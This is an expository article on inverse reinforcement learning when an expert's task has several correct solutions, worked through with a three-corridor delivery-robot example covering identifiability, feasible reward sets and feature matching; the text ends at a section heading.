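# Inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's task has several right solutions

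## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and when does a task have several right solutions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an objective from observed behaviour. It starts from demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions recorded from an expert, a person or program assumed to be good at the task. The result is a reward function, which scores states or actions. A second agent can then train on that reward function and may learn to do the task too. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They intended it for teaching machines skilled behaviour and for finding out what reward function a natural system is maximising.

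Many tasks have more than one right solution. A driver may take the same road into town every day even if another is equally good. Recordings of that driver don't show whether the other road is just as good, a little worse or dangerous. Each possibility corresponds to a different reward function, and an agent trained on the wrong one may behave well for a long time before the error shows.

### Rewards, policies and returns

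Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and searches for good behaviour. Its usual setting is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state;
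- a reward function R;
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. An optimal policy, or optimum, attains the highest possible value from every state. A task can have more than one optimal policy.

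In chess, the reward function is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most tasks don't have an obvious reward function. Arora and Doshi use the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer might give +1 for each action that reduces the difference in speed between the merging car and a car on the freeway. But this ignores the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and tune them by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates the reward function from recordings of drivers merging. It assumes that the drivers are maximising some unknown function, called the true reward. The estimate is called the learned reward.

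### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state, without using a reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe behaviour cloning as learning how an expert solves a task and inverse reinforcement learning as learning why the expert acts that way.

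*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and learns from an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, and it can fail at intersections the expert never visited. An IRL method could learn that the expert's roads tend to have higher speed limits and fewer stop signs. The robot can then look for such roads anywhere, including on routes quite unlike the expert's. Cloning errors also accumulate, because small mistakes carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations barely cover, where it makes more mistakes.

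Ng and Russell, quoted in Jordan Alexander's 2018 introduction *Learning from humans* in The Gradient, call the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Transferability is the main practical argument for IRL over cloning, because a learned reward can be used in an environment that differs from the expert's. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

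### Ng and Russell's condition

To get from behaviour to reward, a method needs an assumption that links the two. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert's policy is optimal, and then characterised every reward function for which this holds. Take a finite set of states and a reward that depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name a₁. Write P₁ for the matrix of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ for the matrix under some other action a, I for the identity matrix, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The theorem, as The Gradient states it, is that the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

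(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry.

Let V be the list of state values when the agent follows the expert's policy. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states a₁ leads to, so V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The condition therefore amounts to P₁V ≥ PₐV, which means that from every state, the expert's action leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, derives this from Bellman's optimality principle, by which an optimal policy takes a highest-valued action in each state. The immediate reward doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same whichever action the expert takes.

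Because the condition uses ≥ rather than >, any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies it for any expert by making the left side zero. A strict inequality would exclude these useless answers, but it would also exclude every reward under which another action is as good as the expert's, including the true reward in a task with two equally good solutions.

Many rewards can fit the same expert behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called "degeneracy". They proposed heuristics for choosing among these rewards. One favours rewards that give a large gap in value between the expert's action and the next best. Another favours small rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. Together they can steer the method away from the zero reward when a better one exists, but the first also disfavours rewards under which several actions tie for best.

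### Three routes to one goal

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a start to a goal in two steps. It first enters one of three corridors, A, B or C, and then moves from there to the goal, where the task ends. The true reward is +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering C, which has a wet floor. Without discounting, the routes through A and B each have a return of 1, and the route through C has a return of 0. The task requirement, which is defined without reference to any demonstration, is to reach the goal without crossing a wet floor, so only A and B are acceptable solutions. The expert always takes A.

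The only choice is at the start, so Ng and Russell's condition constrains the reward only there. It requires A to be worth at least as much as either B or C. Every route ends at the goal, so the goal's reward cancels, leaving R(A) ≥ R(B) and R(A) ≥ R(C). Further demonstrations of route A yield the same two inequalities.

The demonstrations don't show whether the goal is worth reaching, because the expert had to reach it. If the robot could also have stayed at the start forever with no reward, the expert's choice to set off would have shown that R(A) plus the goal's reward is at least zero. How much a demonstration reveals depends on the alternatives available in the environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows the same dependence in two-by-three grids. When all optimal demonstrations are available, some layouts confine the reward to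 a narrow range and others leave a wide one.

Three of the many rewards that satisfy the two inequalities are enough for what follows.

| Reward function | Where the reward falls | Returns via A, B, C | Optimal routes | Optimal routes if A is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | +1 at the goal, −1 in C | 1, 1, 0 | A and B | B |
| Goal-only reward | +1 at the goal | 1, 1, 1 | A, B and C | B and C |
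| A-bonus reward | +1 at the goal, +1 in A | 2, 1, 1 | A | B and C |

A method can easily arrive at either of the wrong rewards. Methods usually build the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state or action. Without a feature for wet floors, a method may find nothing better than the goal-only reward. The A-bonus reward treats the expert's habit as part of the objective.

The A-bonus reward permits only A, the route the expert took. The true reward also permits B, which the expert never showed but which meets the requirement equally well. The goal-only reward permits all three routes, including C, which earns the full return but fails the task by crossing the wet floor. An agent that trains on the goal-only reward and picks at random among tied routes will take C one time in three.

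Whether B counts as a success depends on the task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that some tasks require the expert's precise trajectory, while others allow a different path to a similar result. If the building's staff expected robots only in corridor A, the robot would have to use A, and the true reward would be different.

### Two ambiguities

The example contains two kinds of ambiguity that are easy to confuse.

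Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Always taking route A is consistent with returns of (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and even (0, 0, 0), and the learner cannot tell which is correct, even with more data of the same kind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that the reward cannot be identified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. All the rewards that fit make up the feasible reward set, which *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes as the entire set of objectives that the expert may be optimising. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, returns of (10, 10, 0) and (1, 1, 0) rank the routes identically. The ambiguity is a problem when rewards agree that A is optimal but disagree about the routes the expert did not take.

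One reward function can also have many optimal behaviours. If the routes through A and B are both optimal, even someone who knew the true reward exactly could not predict which one an agent would take, because the ambiguity is part of the task. Choosing between the routes at random, with any probabilities, is optimal too, so two optimal routes give infinitely many optimal policies.

The distinction matters when scoring a learned policy. Arora and Doshi describe two measures. The first is the share of the expert's state-action pairs that the learned policy matches. In the example, those pairs are "at the start, go to A" and "in A, go to the goal". A policy that heads for B misses the first pair but matches the second, since corridor A offers only one action, so it scores 50%. A policy that heads for C also scores 50%. The second measure, inverse learning error, is the difference in value between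 the expert's policy and the learned one under the true reward. At the start, this error is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so it correctly separates B from C. But computing it requires the true reward, which nobody has outside experiments.

Exact ties between optimal actions can arise because people do not draw task rewards at random. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win makes every winning line of play equally good, at least without discounting. Coarse rewards in small environments also tie easily, and the grid diagrams in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* have one arrow for each tied optimal action. Rawat and Rust remark that generically a single action attains the maximum in each state. This is surely right for rewards drawn at random, since the slightest change to corridor A or B would break the tie.

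The problem also arises without exact ties. Suppose corridor B were slightly longer, with a return of 0.95. A would then be the only optimal choice, but B would still be acceptable because it meets the requirement. An expert who always took A would be behaving optimally, but this behaviour would fit a reward that gives B a return of 0.95 just as well as one that gives it −5.

### When the expert's route is closed

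In the original building, the A-bonus reward looks like the safest of the three because an agent trained on it always does what the expert did. Now suppose somebody blocks corridor A. The true reward gives 1 for B and 0 for C, so an agent trained on it goes through B. The A-bonus reward gives 1 for each, because without the bonus it is the same as the goal-only reward. An agent that breaks this tie with a coin toss crosses the wet floor half the time, so its average true return is 0.5 when it could have been 1. A cloned policy does no better, because the only thing it has learned to do at the start is go to A.

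Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as the general situation in IRL. Rewards that explain the same behaviour can induce different optimal policies in a new environment, and without further information someone has to choose a criterion for deciding which policy to deploy. Ng and Russell's claim about transfer therefore holds for the true reward, and for rewards close enough to it in the respects that matter in the new environment, but not for every reward that fits the demonstrations. Trials in the original building would not have exposed the fault, because the A-bonus agent matches the expert on every run there.

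The agent needed to know that C has a wet floor. The expert's avoidance of C might have shown this if the expert had sometimes used B, but the expert never entered either corridor, so the demonstrations don't distinguish between them.

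## Can demonstrations show which other solutions the expert would accept?

Demonstrations generally can't show which other solutions the expert would accept. If an expert always takes the same route, we can infer that no other route is better, but not whether the others are worse or by how much. Learning more requires an assumption about how the expert chooses when several actions are good, and the usual assumptions can be badly wrong when the expert is simply following a habit.

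### The feasible reward set

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, define the feasible reward set for an environment with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards between −1 and 1. Write J(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward function r, and J*(r) for the highest expected return that any policy attains under r. If πᴱ is the expert's policy, the feasible reward set is

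{ r : J(πᴱ, r) = J*(r) }.

This definition requires the expert's action to be optimal only in the states the expert reaches, whereas Ng and Russell's condition required it in every state. In the three-route example, if G(A), G(B) and G(C) are the returns of the three routes, the feasible reward set of the expert who always takes A contains every reward function with G(A) ≥ G(B) and G(A) ≥ G(C).

The equation in the definition includes only the expert's policy. Any other policy can match J*(r) or fall short of it by any amount, and r still belongs to the set. Lazzati and colleagues illustrate this with an expert who chooses between a muffin, a cake and some bad vegetable soup. The true rewards are +1 for the muffin, +0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup, so the expert always eats the muffin. An observer learns that the muffin is at least as good as the other two, but a reward function that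 swaps the values of the cake and the soup is just as feasible as the true one.

### Three conditions that fall short

An agent needs one reward function to train on, so one has to be picked from the set. Lazzati and colleagues look for a property of the learned reward that would make this choice safe. By safe, they mean that any policy within ε of the optimum under the learned reward is guaranteed to be within f(ε) of the optimum under the true reward, for some function f, in the same environment. They allow for ε because training rarely finds an exact optimum. They examine three plausible conditions and find that none of them gives this guarantee.

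Requiring the learned reward to belong to the feasible reward set ensures only that the expert's policy is optimal under it. Other policies may also be optimal, and the requirement doesn't restrict which ones. The goal-only reward from the three-route example meets the requirement but also makes route C optimal.

Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimum removes such ties, but an agent that stops at a nearly optimal policy may still behave badly. If the bonus for corridor A is only 0.01, the returns are (1.01, 1, 1) and A is the only optimum. An agent that accepts any policy with a return within 0.01 of the best may then cross the wet floor on every run.

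We can also require only that the expert be nearly optimal, which makes sense when experts err and data are noisy. But this allows reward functions whose optimum the expert would hate. In the food example, a reward function of +0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and +1 for the soup puts the expert within 0.01 of the optimum, and an agent trained on it eats the soup.

| Condition on the learned reward | Returns via A, B, C that meet it | How the agent can end up in C |
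|---|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | 1, 1, 1 | C ties with A |
| The expert is the only optimum | 1.01, 1, 1 | Training stops 0.01 short of the best |
| The expert is within 0.01 of the optimum | 1, 1, 1.01 | C is the only optimum |

The objection to a unique optimum depends on the size of the gap between the best and second-best returns. Under the original A-bonus reward, with returns (2, 1, 1), a policy that leaves route A with probability q loses q in expected return. A policy within ε of the optimum therefore leaves A with probability at most ε, and its true return is at most ε below the best. The guarantee holds here only because every nearly optimal policy is nearly a copy of the expert.

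Lazzati and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the general case. The guarantee is certain to hold only if every policy that is nearly optimal under the learned reward takes the same actions in the same states as the expert, at almost the same frequencies. This is because expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, two policies whose frequencies differ by a total of ε differ in return by at most ε, whatever the true reward is.

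Route B fails this test as badly as route C does. Neither shares a step with route A, so each route's frequencies differ from the expert's by a total of 4, the maximum for two steps. A guarantee based only on the demonstrations therefore excludes every solution that looks very different from the expert's, including the good ones.

### Why no algorithm can fill the gap

A cleverer choice of reward function might seem to help. Lazzati and colleagues rule this out with a short impossibility result, their Proposition C.1. They measure the distance between two reward functions as the largest difference in expected return that any policy shows between them:

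d(r, r′) = max over π of |J(π, r) − J(π, r′)|.

A learned reward close to the true one would give every policy about the right value, including policies the expert never used. According to one proposition, no algorithm can reliably learn such a reward from demonstrations, even if it is given the expert's exact policy and a perfect description of the environment.

The proof uses the fact that the algorithm receives only the environment and πᴱ, which are the same whichever member of the feasible reward set is the true reward. Its output therefore can't depend on which one it is. If two members of the set are a distance c apart, no output is closer than c/2 to both, so the algorithm's error is at least c/2 for at least one of them. If the algorithm randomises, its error for at least one of them is c/2 or more at least half the time. In the three-route example, the true reward gives returns of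 (1, 1, 0) and the goal-only reward gives (1, 1, 1), so c is 1. An algorithm that outputs the midpoint, giving C a return of 0.5, is wrong by 0.5 in either case.

This distance is strict enough to put two reward functions far apart even if they differ only in scale, which is harmless. But the result also applies to reward functions that rank the corridors differently. Suppose the wet floor could be in B instead of C, which would make the true returns (1, 0, 1). An expert who always takes A fits this reward function and the original one equally well. Any ranking of B against C is wrong for at least one of them, however the learner scales its rewards.

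The proposition is about judging policies other than the expert's. It doesn't imply that the agent must perform badly, because in the original building the agent can always copy the expert and do as well.

Some earlier papers on the feasible reward set offer efficient algorithms with guarantees in this same distance, which appears to contradict the result. Lazzati and colleagues explain that these algorithms can produce a close match for each candidate true reward, provided someone specifies the candidate by the value of each state and the relative merit of each action. Demonstrations don't show the relative merit of actions the expert never took.

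### How the expert picks among good actions

The expert in the argument so far always takes A. An expert who sometimes takes A and sometimes B, but never C, reveals more about which solutions they would accept. How much more depends on what the observer can assume about how the expert chooses.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it gives every optimal action a positive probability. If the observer knows that the expert behaves this way, an unused action is evidence: it must be suboptimal. They prove that such a policy determines the reward function up to changes that keep the same optimal actions in every state. In their formal statement, R₂ is indistinguishable from R₁ if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies, for every state s and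 action a,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here s′ is the next state and E averages over where the action may lead. The function Ψ plays the part of the state values under R₂, so the condition is Bellman's optimality equation with the set of best actions fixed in advance.

The table applies this to the corridors.

| What the expert does | What the observer assumes about unused routes | What follows |
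|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | They may be optimal too | G(A) ≥ G(B) and G(A) ≥ G(C) |
| Always takes A | They are suboptimal | G(A) > G(B) and G(A) > G(C) |
| Takes A and B | They may be optimal too | G(A) = G(B) ≥ G(C) |
| Takes A and B | They are suboptimal | G(A) = G(B) > G(C) |

Only the last row gives the fully correct answer, and it requires both a varied expert and a correct assumption about that expert. Even then, the demonstrations don't show how far C falls short, because the expert never enters C. A small sample can also leave out a solution the expert accepts. An expert who takes B at random in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of never taking it in 100 recordings.

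Skalse and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that, without the assumption, further reward functions fit the same policy, including the zero reward. They add that making the assumption wrongly has mild consequences for training, because the learned reward will not make a bad action optimal. In the second row of the table, for instance, the observer wrongly rejects B but rightly rejects C. Their assessment is fair for someone who wants one working policy in the original building, but too generous for someone who wants to know whether the expert would accept B, because the observer has mistaken a habit for a preference.

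Skalse and colleagues also need to assume that the expert's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise, an expert who is indifferent between A and B could take A with a probability whose decimal digits encode the entire reward function. This is unrealistic, but it shows that the information in a demonstration depends on how the expert breaks ties.

Lazzati and colleagues give an example in which the expert's choice in one state greatly narrows the possible rewards. The task lasts one step and offers two actions, say left and right, in each of many states. The reward is an unknown weight θ times a feature that equals 1 for left and 0 for right. An expert who goes left everywhere is optimal for any θ ≥ 0. If the expert goes right in a single state, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others still require θ ≥ 0, so only θ = 0 remains.

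Now suppose θ is 0, so the expert is indifferent in every state and both behaviours are optimal. An observer who sees the lone exception can be certain of the indifference, but one who doesn't can't tell it from a strong preference for left. Since the exception might be in any state, Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that the number of expert samples needed to learn the feasible reward set can grow in proportion to the number of states.

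### Experts who sometimes take worse actions

Many methods avoid the problem by assuming an imperfect expert who follows a soft-optimal policy. Such a policy maximises the return plus a bonus for randomness, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The learner can then infer from the frequencies how good each action is, including the ones the expert would rather avoid.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly what such an expert reveals. The bonus at each step is λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a standard measure of randomness. Write V(s) for the best attainable value from state s, bonus included, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a first. The soft-optimal policy is then

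π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). By definition, Q(s, a) is the immediate reward f(s, a) plus γ times the average value of the next state. Substituting this and solving for the reward gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and the sum runs over all next states. The function v stands for the unknown state values. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function at all. For each choice of v there is exactly one reward function that has v as its state values and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy.

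Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent constraints on them, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

In the three-route example with λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert takes A on 42% of runs, B on 42% and C on 16%. A and B are equally frequent, so their returns are equal. The gap in return between A and C is λ log(0.42/0.16), which equals the true gap of 1 when the frequencies aren't rounded. This expert's demonstrations therefore show that B is as good as A and how much worse C is. The calculation requires λ, which Cao and colleagues assume is known. A wrong value scales all the gaps by the same factor but doesn't change the ranking.

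The timing of the reward remains ambiguous. For example, the +1 for finishing route A could instead come on entering the corridor, with nothing at the goal end. Such shifts in time are known as potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching result for reward functions that may also depend on the next state. For these functions, an observer also can't detect a change that moves reward between an action's possible next states while keeping the average the same.

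Neither change to the reward affects which policies are optimal in the environment where the expert acted, but both can matter a great deal in another environment. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's transition probabilities are different in the new environment, moving reward between next states can give that action any average reward there. Observing experts in several environments is one way to narrow down the possible reward functions.

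*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results for fixed-length tasks from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, including continuous ones. It also shows which weights the data can determine when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Two sets of weights lead to the same soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ only along directions in which the IRL method's loss function is flat. These directions form a subspace that doesn't depend on the true weights.

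In the delivery task, the weight on reaching the goal is one such flat direction, because every route reaches the goal and so the weight never affects which route the expert chooses. The weight on a wet-floor feature is identifiable, because a soft-optimal expert sometimes crosses the wet floor.

They also prove that with n demonstrations, the squared error in the identifiable weights, measured by the curvature of the loss, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier bounds on the excess loss of IRL methods shrank only as 1/√n. The new bound holds even if the expert isn't soft-optimal for any reward function the method can represent, but the estimate then approaches the weights whose soft-optimal policy best fits the expert's behaviour, and these may differ from the expert's objective.

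The drawback is that the expert has to make mistakes. At λ = 1, the expert crosses the wet floor on about one run in six. At λ = 0.25, the expert crosses it on about one run in 110, which is safer, but the observer needs many more recordings to learn how bad C is. In tasks where a failure injures somebody, people train experts to avoid such mistakes, so demonstrations tend to contain little of this evidence.

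### A habitual expert mistaken for a soft-optimal one

Cao and colleagues' theorem requires every action to have a positive probability. An expert who always takes A gives B and C a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite reward function makes this expert soft-optimal. The same holds in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's more general setting, where every soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability density if rewards are bounded.

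A program that assumes a soft-optimal expert will usually produce an answer anyway. Suppose it estimates the probability of each route from N recordings, all of which take route A, and adds one to each route's count to avoid zeros. The estimated gap in return between A and either other route is then λ log(N + 1).

| Recordings, all through A | Estimated gap from A to B (true gap 0) | Estimated gap from A to C (true gap 1) |
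|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

More data makes the estimate for B steadily worse and never separates B from C. The estimated reward ranks A first and ties the other two, as the A-bonus reward does. Limiting the size of the rewards would stop the gaps between A and the other two from growing, but B and C would stay tied if the limit treats them alike.

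The choice of features can make the estimate correct. If the routes differ only in a wet-floor feature, fitting the method to the habitual expert lowers the weight on wet floors and leaves A and B tied, which happens to be correct. But that tie comes from the designer's decision that the identity of the corridor doesn't matter, not from the recordings.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect some mismatch of this kind in almost every application, because the relation between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the expert could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

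How much this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that the inferred preferences don't need to match the expert's real ones for imitation, but they do for understanding the expert. An agent trained on the estimates in the table would deliver its parcels through corridor A without trouble, but a building manager who used the same estimates to judge whether the expert would accept corridor B would be misled.

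### Corners, cones and ties

Geometry helps explain why we learn so little from habits and why learned rewards so rarely contain ties. We can describe a policy for the delivery robot by the probabilities it gives to routes A, B and C. These add up to one, so the possible policies form a triangle with a corner for each route. The expected return is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so finding the best policy is a linear optimisation problem. Larger tasks have the same structure, with the frequencies of state-action pairs in place of route probabilities.

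Inverse linear optimisation infers, from an observed solution, the objectives that would make it optimal. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) describes these objectives in terms of minimising costs instead of maximising returns. Those that make a given corner optimal form a cone, meaning that adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. The cone has as many dimensions as the space of objectives, so an objective inside it can change slightly in any direction without changing the optimum. The corner is the only optimum for objectives inside the cone, but it ties with other points for objectives on the boundary. Seeing the expert choose the same corner again, however many times, doesn't shrink the cone.

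The cone for corner A is defined by the two inequalities given earlier. Adding the same constant to all three returns doesn't change which routes are best, so we can draw the objectives in a plane, where they form three equal wedges, one for each route. The true reward lies on the line between the wedges for A and B. The goal-only reward lies at the point where all three wedges meet, and the A-bonus reward lies along the middle of A's wedge.

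This makes the A-bonus reward hard to avoid. Ahmadi and colleagues mention recent methods that settle the ambiguity by choosing a central member of the cone, such as its incentre or circumcentre. On this sheet, if the expert always takes A, these methods yield the A-bonus reward, up to scale. That is a sensible default when nothing else is known, but it gives B the same reward as C.

The objectives with more than one optimal solution lie on lines in the sheet. Lines have no area, so an objective picked at random from the sheet almost never has more than one. Ahmadi and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of possible solutions is bounded and the objective is drawn from a distribution with a density, the optimum is a single corner of that set with probability one.

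A hand-written reward can contain ties, but a reward fitted to noisy data usually doesn't. In 1,000 runs by the soft-optimal expert with λ = 1, about 422 will go through A and about 422 through B, but the counts will rarely match exactly. The estimated gap between the two routes will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will therefore use only one of the two routes, and which one it uses depends on chance.

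The learned reward almost always breaks ties between routes, except in cases such as when both routes have the same features or when a method rounds small weights to zero. This doesn't harm an agent that needs only one route, but it matters if someone treats the routes that maximize the learned reward as a complete list of what the expert would accept.

A tolerance can help when the data are this informative. The estimated gap between A and C will be close to 1, so a rule that accepts any route within 0.3 of the best would very probably keep A and B and reject C. Someone still has to choose the 0.3, and the rule depends on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal.

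Ahmadi and colleagues respond to the ambiguity by recovering a set of objectives instead of a single one. Their method, pooled inverse optimisation, fits one optimal solution to repeated noisy observations of the same decision and reports it with the whole cone of objectives compatible with it. If the method measures misfit by squared error, only the average of the observations matters, so the problem stays the same size as data accumulate. The expected error in the estimated solution is at most 2σ/√K after K observations, where σ² is the expected squared size of the noise. For linear problems, a further step rounds the estimate to a corner if the loss in fit is small enough. As K grows, the probability that this step recovers the true corner, and with it the full cone, approaches one.

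In experiments with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, the method's median run took 8 milliseconds. The standard formulation, which fits a separate optimal solution to each observation, had already reached its time limit at 100 observations. The method was also applied to survey records of what women with hypertension and diabetes or prediabetes ate. For each woman, it finds the diet closest to her average reported intake that satisfies a set of nutrient limits and identifies which limits are binding.

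For the expert who always takes A, the method would return route A and the two inequalities. These don't settle whether B is acceptable, but they show that the question is open, which a single fitted reward does not. If an expert alternated evenly between A and B, the average would lie halfway along the edge between the two corners, and the only objectives compatible with that point are those under which A and B tie.

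## Which solution does each learning method lead to?

When an expert always takes route A, a cone of reward functions is consistent with that behavior. Every learning method needs a rule for deriving one policy from this cone. Some rules yield a policy that takes only A, some also allow B, and a few let the robot enter C. The outcome often depends more on the features the designer supplies than on the method.

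Two lists of features are enough to show this. Corridor features record which corridor the robot enters and whether it reaches the goal. Hazard features record only whether the robot reaches the goal and whether it crosses a wet floor. Either list can express the true reward. The expert takes corridor A on every run, except in a few variations where it takes A a different number of times.

### Feature matching

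Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to guarantee a good policy without finding the true reward. They assume that the reward in each state is a weighted sum w·φ(s) of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The expected return of a policy π is then

E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

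The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on average. Suppose these lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μᴱ. For any permitted weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μᴱ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μᴱ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of w is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A policy that matches the expert's features therefore earns nearly the expert's return, whatever the true weights are.

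With hazard features, listed as (goal, wet floor), routes A and B both have feature expectations (1, 0), and route C has (1, 1). B and any mixture of A and B match A exactly, so the guarantee covers them in full. With corridor features, the expectations of A and B are √2 apart, and the only way to match A exactly is to take A every time.

Lazzati and colleagues showed that demonstrations alone can't guarantee that a solution unlike the expert's is good. Hazard features make a guarantee possible because the designer has asserted that nothing else about a corridor affects the reward. If the designer is wrong, the guarantee weakens. Abbeel and Ng show that when part of the true reward lies outside the features, the policy's shortfall is at most on the order of the largest missing reward in any state. Suppose the designer forgets the wet-floor feature. All three routes then have the same features,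 the missing reward is −1 in corridor C, and a robot that takes C falls short by exactly 1, which the weakened guarantee allows.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then trains a policy that is optimal for those weights. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most ε. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each set of weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far.

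On the delivery task, the result depends on the random policy the algorithm starts from. Suppose the algorithm has hazard features. If it starts with C, the first weights are 0 for the goal and −1 for wet floors, so A and B tie. The next policy takes one of them, and the search ends. If it starts with B, the margin is immediately zero, and the algorithm stops with an acceptable policy without learning anything about wet floors.

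Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment also reproduced the demonstrated behavior without reliably recovering the reward. One of them demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the algorithm reproduced every style qualitatively. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the learned policy also stayed in that lane. Its reward weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left and −0.51 for the right. The demonstrator never entered either side lane, so the recording gives no reason to rank left above right. Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

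Few features also mean few demonstrations are enough. The number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. In a 128-by-128 grid with one feature for each of 64 regions, a few expert trajectories brought the algorithm close to the expert's performance. Copying the expert's actions state by state took far more trajectories. The algorithm needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng specified which regions had non-zero rewards.

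Neu and Szepesvári (2007) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the features also need suitable scales. If the designer records a wet-floor crossing as 0.01 instead of 1, route C lies only 0.01 from the expert, so a search with a tolerance of 0.01 may accept it. The true weight on that feature would have to be −100, far outside the limit that the guarantee assumes.

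Matching can also be too strict. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe a whole family of methods by the class of cost functions that each one considers. A cost is a negative reward. The learner looks for a policy π that does at least as well as the expert under every cost c in the class 𝒞, by minimising the worst case

δ(π) = max over c in 𝒞 of [expected cost of π − expected cost of the expert].

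If the cost weights can be positive or negative and the weight vector has length at most 1, this worst case equals the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. Feature matching is therefore one member of the family, and the class of costs determines which differences from the expert count.

The soft-optimal expert crosses the wet floor on 16% of runs, and an agent that matches features will do the same, because a class of cost functions with weights of either sign includes one that rewards wet floors. Methods by Syed and Schapire, which Ho and colleagues also cover, allow only non-negative weights on a list of known costs. If wet floors are on that list, an agent that never crosses one does better than the expert. The designer has already specified that wet floors are bad, and the demonstrations only help to set the standard the agent is measured against.

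### Maximum margin

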